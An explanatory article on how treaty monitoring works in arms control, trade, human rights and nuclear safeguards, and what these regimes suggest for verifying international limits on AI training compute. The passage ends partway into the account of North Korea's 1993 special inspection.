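# How arms-control and trade treaties are monitored, and what this implies for verifying AI compute agreements

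## What treaty monitoring is and what an AI compute agreement would monitor

Treaty monitoring means gathering information about whether the parties to a treaty do what it requires. Governments use very different methods to monitor agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons, missiles, nuclear tests and trade. Under some agreements, inspectors visit factories on a schedule, while under others nobody checks compliance until an injured party complains. A newer question is whether any of these methods would work for an agreement on AI compute, meaning the specialized chips that developers use to train and operate AI models, and the calculations run on those chips.

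A government that signs a treaty knows whether it is complying, but the other signatories mostly do not. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) traces the need for monitoring to this gap in knowledge, since a party may neglect its own duties while it benefits from everyone else's restraint. Each party therefore fears being the only one to comply, which in arms control could leave it weaker than a rival who cheated.

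Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the problem into a model with two states, one of which could arm in secret. If the other state has only its own intelligence to go on, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is what the cheater expects to gain, which is the chance λ that a secret program succeeds in a given period, times the advantage G from the new weapons, minus the program's cost k. The factor δ discounts later payoffs. The left side is what the cheater expects to lose. S is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is also the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses that reward if the program succeeds, because the weapons then become visible, or if it fails and the other state detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ.

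Letting inspectors in raises τ, but it may also show them things that would help in an attack. Coe and Vaynman argue that this risk is the main reason arms control is rare.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Verification means using the results of monitoring to judge whether a party is complying. Enforcement is how the other parties respond to a violation, from a diplomatic protest to leaving the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the judgment as more political than technical, because the data are rarely complete and the treaty text is sometimes vague. Ifft's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014) distinguishes monitoring from verification but then uses the two terms interchangeably.

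A Cold War dispute illustrates these steps. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build large early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outward. In the early 1980s, American monitoring detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Verification followed when American officials compared the site with the treaty text and concluded that it broke the treaty. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. No independent body could have compelled the Soviet Union to comply. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) recounts that the United States raised the matter in the treaty's joint commission in 1983, and that the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

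In nuclear non-proliferation, by contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to governments, chiefly by reporting them to the UN Security Council.

The usual American standard for verification, according to the Congressional Research Service, is confidence in detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset the threat. Verification is not expected to catch every violation.

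### How states gather the information

Five forms of monitoring recur across treaties.

- Self-reporting is a state's own account of its compliance, and a declaration is a self-report that lists specific sites, items or activities. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, for example, declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, as Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes.
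- A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly selected visit to a declared site, and it needs no suspicion. Inspectors from the IAEA (2022) check that a nuclear plant's reports match its records and that the material is where the state says it is.
- A special investigation is an inquiry that starts from a suspicion; treaties variously call it a special, challenge or on-site inspection. The IAEA may seek one when a state's explanations and the results of routine visits leave it unable to do its job.
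- A complaint is a formal accusation by one party against another. World Trade Organization rules bite only when a member state files one, an arrangement that depends on victims noticing the harm themselves.
- National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. Under some of their treaties the United States and the Soviet Union had little else with which to track each other's missiles.

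Some treaty organizations use only one form of monitoring. Dai notes that most human rights bodies rarely do more than collect governments' reports. Where the stakes are higher, states combine several forms, because each leaves a gap that another can fill.

A declaration gives inspectors something to check. An inspector who counts forty containers in a storage hall learns very little unless a document states how many there should be. But the visit covers only that hall on that day. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), satellites and other remote intelligence are the only way to look for prohibited activity at other times and places. Satellite images seldom establish what happens inside a building, so inspectors still have to visit.

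According to Baker, nuclear non-proliferation monitoring starts with the state declaring its nuclear material, and inspectors regularly verify the accounts. Meanwhile, national intelligence agencies volunteer tips about sites missing from the declaration, and the IAEA opens a special investigation into any that look suspicious.

### Training runs, FLOP and compute thresholds

To apply any of this to AI, an agreement needs something that inspectors can count. Most proposals choose the computation that goes into training.

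An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, which start out more or less arbitrary. In a training run, the developer's software feeds text, images or other data into the model, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this a vast number of times. Using the finished model, for instance to answer customers' questions, is called inference. Most chips that can be used for inference can also be used for training.

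Every adjustment consists of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip or data center is its FLOP per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that proposes a treaty-based pause on AI, uses total FLOP as a stand-in for what a model may be able to do and FLOP per second as a measure of what a cluster of chips could train.

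The total is simple to estimate: multiply the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and by the time they run. Take a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Suppose the chips reach 40% of their top speed, since they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and suppose the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Then:

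10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

A single chip would need nearly 2,500 years for the same work. Developers therefore split it among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results over fast connections, so they are usually housed together in one large data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a 10,000-chip facility of this kind draws about 10 megawatts.

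A compute threshold is the amount of computation, or the number of chips, above which a rule applies. Some domestic rules already use such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and puts extra duties on its developer. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

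Proposals for international agreements differ far more. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that four set a numerical threshold. The strictest is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The most permissive are *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025. The last column below shows how long the 10,000-chip cluster would take to reach each threshold.

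| Rule or proposal | Training threshold | Consequence above it | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring | 42 minutes |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | 3 days |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibition | 29 days |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 FLOP | Extra duties for the developer | 29 days |
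| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP | Reporting to the government | 9.5 months |
| *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | Prohibition | 8 years |

The length of a training run matters for monitoring because an inspector who visits once a quarter could miss a 90-day run almost entirely. A given run also takes less time on a larger cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier developers, those building the most capable models, were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

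Some thresholds apply to computing speed instead of total computation. Executive Order 14110 also covered clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents, while the draft by Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Speed is easier to inspect in one respect, because inspectors can count chips before any training begins, whereas checking total computation requires finding out what the chips did over weeks or months.

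Neither kind of limit measures danger directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favors halting frontier development, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy. Developers can reduce the training compute they need in several ways, such as building on existing models or letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design and perhaps 10^24 in another that uses more compute during inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training compute for leading systems has doubled roughly every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers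 many more models than its drafters had in mind. An agreement would need a procedure for revising its thresholds.

The same paper points to a more basic weakness in the domestic rules. In treaty terms, the AI Act and the executive order rest on self-reporting, and neither came with an independent technical way to check that the reported compute is accurate or that developers have reported every relevant run.

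### Declared and undeclared compute

No international agreement limits AI compute. The United States and China reached some limited arrangements on AI in 2026, but these do not restrict compute. Researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors would need to establish if governments ever signed such an agreement.

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, monitoring would begin with declarations, as it does for nuclear material. Companies and other organizations would report which clusters of thousands of high-end chips they own and what they run on them. Monitors would then need to check whether the declared chips are used as declared and whether there are chips that nobody has declared.

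Suppose the owner of the 10,000-chip cluster wants to break a ban on large training runs. The owner could declare that the chips are answering customers' questions while they train a new model, or report only part of what the chips do. In both cases, the violation happens in a building that inspectors know about and can ask to enter. The owner could also leave the building off the list. Undeclared compute includes both unreported uses of chips and unreported chips, but the practical difference is large because inspectors already know where a declared data center is.

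Checking declared work and finding undeclared data centers require different tools. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded trace of all data that enters and leaves a data center. The owner must later show that the trace matches the declared work. This method could expose hidden work in a known cluster, but the paper does not cover undeclared clusters. A satellite image may reveal an unlisted data center without showing which calculations run inside.

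Strong monitoring of declared chips cannot make up for weak detection of hidden data centers, or the reverse. If inspectors would catch misuse of declared chips nine times in ten but find a hidden data center only twice in ten, a careful cheater would build the hidden data center, and the agreement's real detection rate would be about 20%. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that a system of checks is roughly as good as its weakest part. The IAEA's earlier system of nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and, by Baker's account, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

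Koopmanschap and Barten treat tracking newly made chips from the factory to a declared data center as a separate task. If that tracking works, inspectors have to search only for chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. Otherwise, the undeclared stock can keep growing while they search.

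## Who detects a violation: victims, states, treaty organizations and campaign groups

IAEA inspectors are mainly responsible for detecting violations of nuclear non-proliferation agreements, while exporters usually discover trade violations when a foreign government blocks their goods. Research on why treaties differ in this way builds on an idea from the study of the US Congress.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

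Members of Congress cannot follow everything that government agencies do to carry out its laws. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of monitoring them. In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies and holding hearings. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this approach as centralized, active and costly. A fire alarm is a procedure that lets citizens and interest groups monitor agencies and alert Congress when something goes wrong. According to Dai, the advantage of fire alarms is that the groups an agency harms most have the strongest motive to watch it, and Congress does not have to pay for their efforts.

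In *Information & International Agreements*, Koremenos and Raustiala (2010) apply the terms "police patrol" and "fire alarm" to treaties. The IAEA's regular visits to nuclear plants resemble a police patrol. The investment treaty between the United States and El Salvador works like a fire alarm, because a firm that thinks the host government has broken the treaty can take the government to an arbitration panel or a national court. Koremenos and Raustiala add a third option, self-help, which in arms control refers to national technical means.

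They think the right method for a treaty depends on who can see the violation. Raustiala observed in earlier work that fire departments do not patrol, because fires do not run away or burn out without a trace. Everyone notices a nuclear test above ground, so a treaty banning such tests needs no monitoring system of its own. A regulation that unfairly keeps out imports is obvious to the importing firms it affects, but few others would spot it. Hardly anyone would come across a secret chemical weapons plant by accident, so somebody has to search for it.

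The comparison with Congress is imperfect because Congress created the agencies it oversees, and most of its laws bind other people. Governments negotiate treaties that bind themselves, so a government that votes for strict inspections abroad also has to let inspectors in at home.

### When victims can do the monitoring

Dai developed these ideas into a theory of who monitors which treaty. She assumes that governments design the monitoring, follow their own interests, and want to get the information as cheaply as they can. She also distinguishes detecting a violation from reporting it to the other parties or the treaty organization, since different people may do each.

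The cheapest source of information is a victim who notices the violation anyway. Whether such a low-cost monitor exists depends on two questions.

- Is the effect apparent or latent? An exporter whose goods are stuck at a border feels the harm at once. Nobody feels a neighbor's secret weapons program, or the gradual loss of the ozone layer, while it is happening.
- Is the source obvious or ambiguous? Fishing crews can tell that their catches are shrinking, but not which country's fleet took too many fish.

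Victims are low-cost monitors, in Dai's sense, only if the effect of a violation is apparent and its source is obvious. "Cost" here means the extra effort victims must make, not government spending. A campaign group that follows whaling ships costs governments nothing, but it is not a low-cost monitor because it has to search for violations.

A victim who knows about a violation may still need a government to take up the case. Dai therefore asks about interest alignment, meaning whether the victims' own government wants to protect them. It trivially does in arms control, where the victims are themselves states, but not when a government mistreats its own citizens. Alignment varies when the victims are firms or people outside the violating country. Governments tend to defend producers more readily than consumers, and a government that wants less pollution from its neighbor may hesitate to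 demand it if its own factories would have to meet the same limits.

Combining the two dimensions gives four arrangements.

| | Victims easily notice the harm and its source | Victims do not easily notice them |
|---|---|---|
| Governments act for the victims | Victims detect violations and their governments bring them to light (trade) | Treaty organizations do both (International Monetary Fund, nuclear non-proliferation) |
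| Governments do not act for the victims | Victims detect violations and campaign groups help bring them to light (human rights) | Campaign groups do both (environment) |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial difficulty on conditions such as a smaller budget deficit. Other governments that have lent to the borrower want to know if it ignores the conditions, because they may lose some of their money, but they cannot easily see how much credit is expanding inside its economy. Local banks and state-owned firms may know, but the conditions hurt them too, so they have little reason to expose a government that eases off. The job of detecting violations therefore falls to the IMF's own staff, who visit the capital, study the economy and report to the executive directors.

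Dai finds the same structure in nuclear non-proliferation. Other states would be the victims of a secret bomb program, but they would usually feel no effect until a test. People inside the country who would object to the program may not know about it. South Africa, for example, kept its nuclear work out of public view for about twenty years. States therefore gave the IAEA money and authority to inspect.

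Human rights violations are easy to detect because victims know what happened to them and who did it. But their government will not report itself, and victims who complain may be abused again. Campaign groups collect the evidence and take it abroad. In Nigeria, two lawyers founded the Civil Liberties Organization in 1987 to represent prisoners held for long periods without charge or trial. Its staff and volunteers visited 65 prisons, and their report led international human rights groups to get involved.

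Environmental treaties fit the table less well. Governments want protection from other countries' pollution, so Dai calls the alignment of interests partial, and campaign groups are often not the only monitors. But these groups have found violations that governments had not revealed. Greenpeace, for example, spotted Russia dumping hundreds of tons of low-level nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan.

The European human rights system lets individuals petition it directly, even though it has far more resources than most human rights bodies. If resources alone determined how violations are detected, one might expect it to send out inspectors. Dai reads this as support for the theory, because even a strong institution leaves detection to the victims when they are the people who know about the violation.

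### Who pays for monitoring

One party usually does the work of monitoring, while many others benefit. A firm that documents an illegal trade barrier and lobbies its government about it may also help its competitors. A government that funds inspectors makes every other member safer, including members that contribute nothing. This creates a collective-action problem, because nobody monitors if everyone waits for someone else to do it. Dai has a different answer for each kind of monitor.

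A treaty organization can function if a few states have so much at stake that they would pay its full cost if necessary. Large creditors have this incentive in the IMF. Firms can get their government's attention even if only a small part of the industry complains, and a firm that complains can hope for a settlement that favors its own products over its rivals'. Campaign groups depend partly on publicity, since exposing violations brings them members and income.

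Dai acknowledges a drawback to the last answer, which is that groups that depend on publicity choose their targets and do not check every party. When Greenpeace confronted a Soviet whaling fleet, it circulated a picture of a harpoon flying over one of its inflatable boats. The picture was good at moving public opinion but showed little about overall Soviet compliance. In Dai's view, free riding of this and other kinds affects how well an arrangement works, but the basic choice of monitor still follows from the table.

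Dai uses the theory to caution reformers who want environmental treaties to copy the inspections used in nuclear or chemical weapons agreements. Governments with mixed feelings about an environmental rule are unlikely to give inspectors enough money or authority. It may be more productive to help people report what they already know, as the European petition system does.

The warning is about what governments will sustain. Dai says explicitly that the arrangements they choose may not be the ones that catch the most violations. The cheapest arrangement that governments will accept can still miss many violations.

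Dai also sets aside two rival explanations. The first is that strong states may build strong institutions where it suits them. Dai replies that this does not explain why powerful states have IMF staff monitor loans but leave much of the monitoring of trade to private firms. The second is neutrality, since findings from an independent body may carry more weight than accusations from a rival, but Dai replies that this does not explain where the information comes from. Both replies are reasonable as far as they go, but the evidence for Dai's own theory is limited. Dai chose the cases to illustrate the theory and placed each in the table by judgment, so they show that it can account for well-known treaties, but not how well it would predict a new one.

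### Inspections reveal more than compliance

Nearly all arms control would fall in the table's upper right cell, because the victims are states and the weapons are hard to see. Yet some arms treaties have no inspectors, and most weapons are under no treaty. Saving money on monitoring cannot explain this, because Coe and Vaynman regard the cost of inspections as negligible next to that of arming or war. In their account, the more serious drawback is that inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying.

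Besides making the chance of detection, τ, high enough to deter cheating, a deal with inspections must therefore meet a second condition, which in simplified notation is

1 + δW + E ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is the total value the two states can share, if the issues in dispute are worth 1 in each period and δ discounts the future. W is what the inspecting state could get by attacking, or by building up its own arms, using what the inspectors had seen. E is what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The 1 on the left stands for the current period, in which the two states have already accepted a settlement. If the left side is larger, no division of the value can satisfy both states, and one of them will break the deal.

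More intrusive inspections increase W. The temptation to cheat thus sets a minimum for the level of inspection, τ, and the risk of exposing secrets sets a maximum. When the minimum is above the maximum, no level of inspection works. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum, and a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

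Sometimes a state's own intelligence is enough to detect violations. Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one somehow. The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, which would have needed inspections because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to military use. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material had become, and no agreement followed.

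According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the UN inspectors sent after the 1991 Gulf War. Nearly all the obstructed visits were to sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. The office's job was to conceal the weapons programs, but it also protected Saddam personally, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

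Coe and Vaynman argue that without this conflict between transparency and security, the United States could have confirmed that Iraq was complying, and the 2003 war would not have happened. This assumes that Washington's hostility to Saddam was mainly about the weapons. The narrower point, that a state may have reasons to block inspectors even when it has no banned weapons, does not depend on it.

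Coe and Vaynman accept that, in principle, a neutral treaty organization could inspect everything and tell the monitoring state only whether the inspected state complies. In practice, the monitoring state has to trust the organization to report violations, and the inspected state has to trust it to keep spies out, which Iraq had good reason to doubt.

### When civilian and military technology overlap

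The technology partly determines how far inspections must go and how much they expose. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) measures the overlap in two ways.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on how the technology looks, how it is made and deployed, and how quickly it could be converted from one use to the other. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Long-range rockets have few uses, but ships and aircraft have many, so inspecting shipyards and aircraft factories could reveal much that is unrelated to the agreement.

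In Coe and Vaynman's terms, poor distinguishability raises the minimum level of inspection, and high integration lowers the maximum. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies by both measures and compared the results with the history of arms control.

- Long-range ballistic missiles are distinguishable and have few other uses, which gave negotiators the widest choice of monitoring methods.
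- Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but has a fairly narrow range of uses. States need intensive inspections and can usually tolerate them.
- Aircraft and naval vessels are widespread but easier to tell apart from civilian models. Agreements on them have used national intelligence or inspections with limited access.
- Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons are both hard to distinguish and widespread. States have reached almost no agreements on them, and Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone".

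A technology can move between these groups. In 1921 British officials saw little difference between commercial and military aviation, and this was one reason the interwar talks on air forces failed.

Vaynman and Volpe try to separate the effect of technology from the effects of politics and power, which is difficult with 24 cases and simple high-or-low ratings. They do not claim that technology decides the outcome. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks gives biological weapons as an example. Military uses of biotechnology are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology is deeply embedded in civilian industry, but negotiations on an inspection system also broke down over export controls and commercial confidentiality. Vaynman has since put more weight on domestic politics. According to New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused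 by leadership changes or social unrest can make rivals more willing to limit arms.

### Monitors who stay silent

Detecting a violation is of little use if the monitor doesn't report it. *A strategic theory of effective monitoring arrangements for international institutions* (Sanchez and Urpelainen, 2014) models monitors with their own interests, who may neglect the work or take bribes from violators. Whether monitoring works depends largely on how profitable collusion is, what happens after a violation becomes public, and how likely a dishonest monitor is to be caught later.

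The Basel Convention restricts exports of hazardous waste to countries that cannot dispose of it safely. Criminal networks have shipped Italian waste abroad after bribing or blackmailing the officials who were supposed to check it. Legambiente, an Italian environmental group, reported that customs officers seized 7,400 tons of illegal exports in 2011.

In the model, severe sanctions can weaken monitoring, because a monitor who wants the treaty to survive may not report a violation if doing so would make the treaty collapse. Sanchez and Urpelainen also find that monitors who care about the treaty's purpose generally do better than neutral bureaucrats.

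This is hard to reconcile with Coe and Vaynman's requirement that both sides trust the monitor. A committed campaigner may report more violations than an impartial official, but a government with secrets to protect is less likely to let the campaigner in.

### What counts of treaties show

Two datasets allow a broader test than a few famous cases. Koremenos and Raustiala drew 235 agreements at random from the United Nations Treaty Series. At least two trained coders read each agreement and recorded whether it creates a monitoring system, who does the monitoring, and whether monitoring is regular (which includes self-reporting) or happens only after an allegation.

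| Subject | Agreements with a monitoring system | Of these, monitored only after an allegation | Share of all agreements that give campaign groups a formal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 60 of 103 | 63% | 0% |
| Environment | 21 of 43 | 5% | 0% |
| Human rights | 24 of 42 | 12% | 10% |
| Security | 29 of 47 | 14% | 0% |

Some of the results fit Dai's theory well. Investors quickly notice when a government seizes their property, and 93% of the investment treaties with monitoring rely on allegations alone, nearly always from the investors. Of the nine disarmament agreements, eight have a monitoring system and five give a role to an existing international organization. Among agreements that provide for collecting compliance data, 83% of those on security include on-site inspections, compared with 41% of those on the environment, 16% of those on human rights and none of those on economics.

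The environmental results fit Dai's account less well. Dai expects campaign groups to do most of the monitoring in this area, but none of the 43 environmental agreements gives them a formal role. However, the coders read the text of treaties, while Dai describes what happens in practice, where a group like Greenpeace can follow a ship without a treaty clause. Earlier case studies that Koremenos and Raustiala cite found that much of the review of environmental treaties took place outside their formal procedures. A better test would trace who found the violations that came to light.

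Koremenos and Raustiala also estimated what makes monitoring more likely, though their draft describes the results as very preliminary. Where states cannot easily observe one another's behavior, the predicted chance that an agreement includes monitoring rises from 44% to 92%. Where states also face another problem that gives them reasons to defect, it rises from 47% to 85%. The chance that someone other than the member states does the monitoring rises from 33% to 71% where such a problem is present, but without one the increase is small and could be due to chance.

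These figures support the idea that governments pay for monitoring when they cannot see violations for themselves and have reason to worry about them. They are a weaker test of Dai's table, because the category "someone other than the member states" groups an investor who sues a government with an IAEA inspector, and Dai's theory treats the two as opposites. The model that predicts whether an agreement has any monitoring classifies 67% of agreements correctly, compared with 57% for guessing "yes" every time.

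A random sample also gives a minor agreement as much weight as a major one. Most of the 11 monetary agreements are small bilateral deals, several of them about British guarantees for countries that agreed to hold a minimum share of sterling. The lack of a monitoring system in all 11 therefore does not necessarily contradict Dai's account of the IMF.

The other dataset covers only arms control. In it, researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University recorded 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) compares who carries out the inspections. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time. Inspectors from an international institution appear 47.4% of the time in multilateral treaties and 4.9% in bilateral ones.

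Andersson Sundén and colleagues give two reasons for having a neutral body carry out inspections. Mutual inspections are practical between two countries but hard to organize among a hundred, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Dai likewise expected treaties with more members to delegate monitoring to an organization. Koremenos and Raustiala estimate that the number of parties has a modest effect. For an agreement with both hidden behavior and reasons to defect, moving from two parties to the average number raises the estimated chance of outside monitoring from 63% to 71%.

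Clauses protecting national technical means are tied even more closely to the number of parties. All ten clauses that forbid interference with these means, and all seven that forbid concealment, are in bilateral treaties. The examples that Andersson Sundén and colleagues name, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, were agreements between Washington and Moscow. It is therefore hard to tell whether the clauses reflect the number of parties or whether they reflect that both parties had good satellites and deeply distrusted each other. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent cases, since each treaty contributes three on average.

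Neither dataset measures how many violations each arrangement caught or missed. A design may be common because it works, because governments find it cheap, or because negotiators copied it from an earlier treaty. Both datasets also leave out negotiations that failed, such as the interwar talks on air and land forces, which broke down partly because Britain would not accept inspectors. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the cases in which inspections would have been most dangerous are missing from the data, and the remaining treaties make inspections look easier to agree on than they are.

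## Nuclear safeguards: routine inspections and special inspections

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, when five states had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These states could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate toward disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire any, and in return kept the right to use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research. These other members must accept safeguards, the IAEA's name for its system of accounts, inspections and monitoring equipment. The five nuclear-weapon states open only selected civilian facilities to inspection.

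Before the NPT, the IAEA's safeguards rules (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) covered only materials, equipment and facilities that the agency had supplied or supervised. Under the NPT, safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's territory.

As Dai points out, other states usually feel no effect of a secret weapons program until a test. By then the new nuclear power may be able to deter anyone who wants to disarm it, so inspectors have to find the program earlier.

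The IAEA mainly tracks uranium and plutonium, not weapons. Baker explains that obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Both elements are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them easier to track than most goods. A state that wants a bomb can take material from its declared civilian stock or produce some in secret. Routine inspections are much better at catching diversion of declared material than secret production.

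### Accounting for nuclear material

Safeguards start with the state's own records. Plant operators weigh and analyze the nuclear material they handle and record every batch. A national authority combines these records for the IAEA, first submitting a full inventory and then reporting each change. The state also submits the design of every nuclear plant so that inspectors can look for pipes or rooms missing from the drawings.

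Besides checking the records, inspectors on a routine visit count and measure the material. They also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which can show whether someone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. An intact seal means nobody has opened the container since the last visit, so inspectors do not have to measure its contents again. At enrichment plants, the agency can also install monitors that track the enrichment level continuously, according to Georgia Tech.

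About once a year the operator takes stock, and inspectors calculate a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg should hold 520 kg. If the count finds 519 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. The gap is rarely zero even when no one has diverted any material, because measurements have errors and some material sticks inside the equipment. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than these causes can explain.

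Accounting for nuclear material gets harder as plants get bigger. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, can handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If its measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty over the year is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. At such plants the IAEA needs to do material balances more often and rely more on cameras and sensors.

The size of gap that matters depends on what a state could do with the missing material. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a nuclear explosion. Critics have long considered these figures too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

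A timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is gone, based on how long a state would need to turn it into a weapon. The goal is one month for highly enriched uranium, as the IAEA (2026) reminded Iran. It is three months for plutonium in used fuel, because the state would first have to extract it, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment.

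### How many items inspectors need to check

Suppose a store holds 400 sealed cans, each with 1 kg of plutonium. To get a significant quantity, the state could empty eight cans and refill them with another heavy metal. Measuring every can would take too long, so inspectors measure a random sample.

If they check n of the N cans, any one falsified can escapes with probability 1 − n/N. All d falsified cans escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b, the chance of missing them all that inspectors are prepared to accept, and solving for n gives

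n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

With N = 400, d = 8 and b = 0.1, the term b^(1/d) is about 0.75, so inspectors must check about 100 cans. The formula slightly overestimates the chance of missing all eight falsified cans because it treats the chances of missing each one as independent. With a sample of 100, the exact chance is 9.8%.

A state that knows the formula could instead empty a single can. Inspectors would need to check 360 cans to have a 90% chance of finding it, but the state would gain only 1 kg. The state could also take 100 g from each of 80 cans. A random sample of 12 would probably include at least one of them, but the inspectors' instruments would have to be precise enough to detect a 10% shortfall. Inspectors therefore combine quick measurements of many items with precise measurements of a few.

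The calculation works for any list of declared items, including chips. It assumes that inspectors always recognize a falsified item when they measure it, and that the state does not know in advance which items they will measure. It also assumes that the list is complete. If the state keeps plutonium in an undeclared building, checking all 400 cans will not reveal it.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was a member of the NPT throughout the 1980s, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the fuel of its research reactors, some of it highly enriched uranium, and found it where Iraq said it was.

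Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium elsewhere at Tuwaitha, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and inspectors did not enter. Iraq was also building a large plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to separate uranium isotopes with giant electromagnets. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient. Western intelligence agencies largely missed Iraq's revival of it.

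After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash program to turn its declared reactor fuel into a single bomb. The plan relied on the months between routine inspections, the gap that timeliness goals are meant to close. Inspectors still found all the fuel in place in November 1990, and the bombing that began in January 1991 interrupted the work.

The UN Security Council then gave inspectors far wider rights than they had under any safeguards agreement, including access to undeclared sites. In June 1991 a team followed a convoy of trucks carrying away parts of the electromagnetic equipment. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors managed to take photographs.

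The routine inspections had accurately accounted for the declared fuel but had not covered the rest of the program, so better sampling would not have revealed it. The IAEA had the legal power to request special inspections, including at undeclared sites, but before 1991 it had never used that power to look for a hidden plant. It also did not regularly use other governments' intelligence. In February 1992 its Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the agency, confirmed that special inspections could extend to undeclared sites.

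### North Korea and the special inspection of 1993

The first serious test came a year later in North Korea. The country had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspections begin until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium from used fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams.

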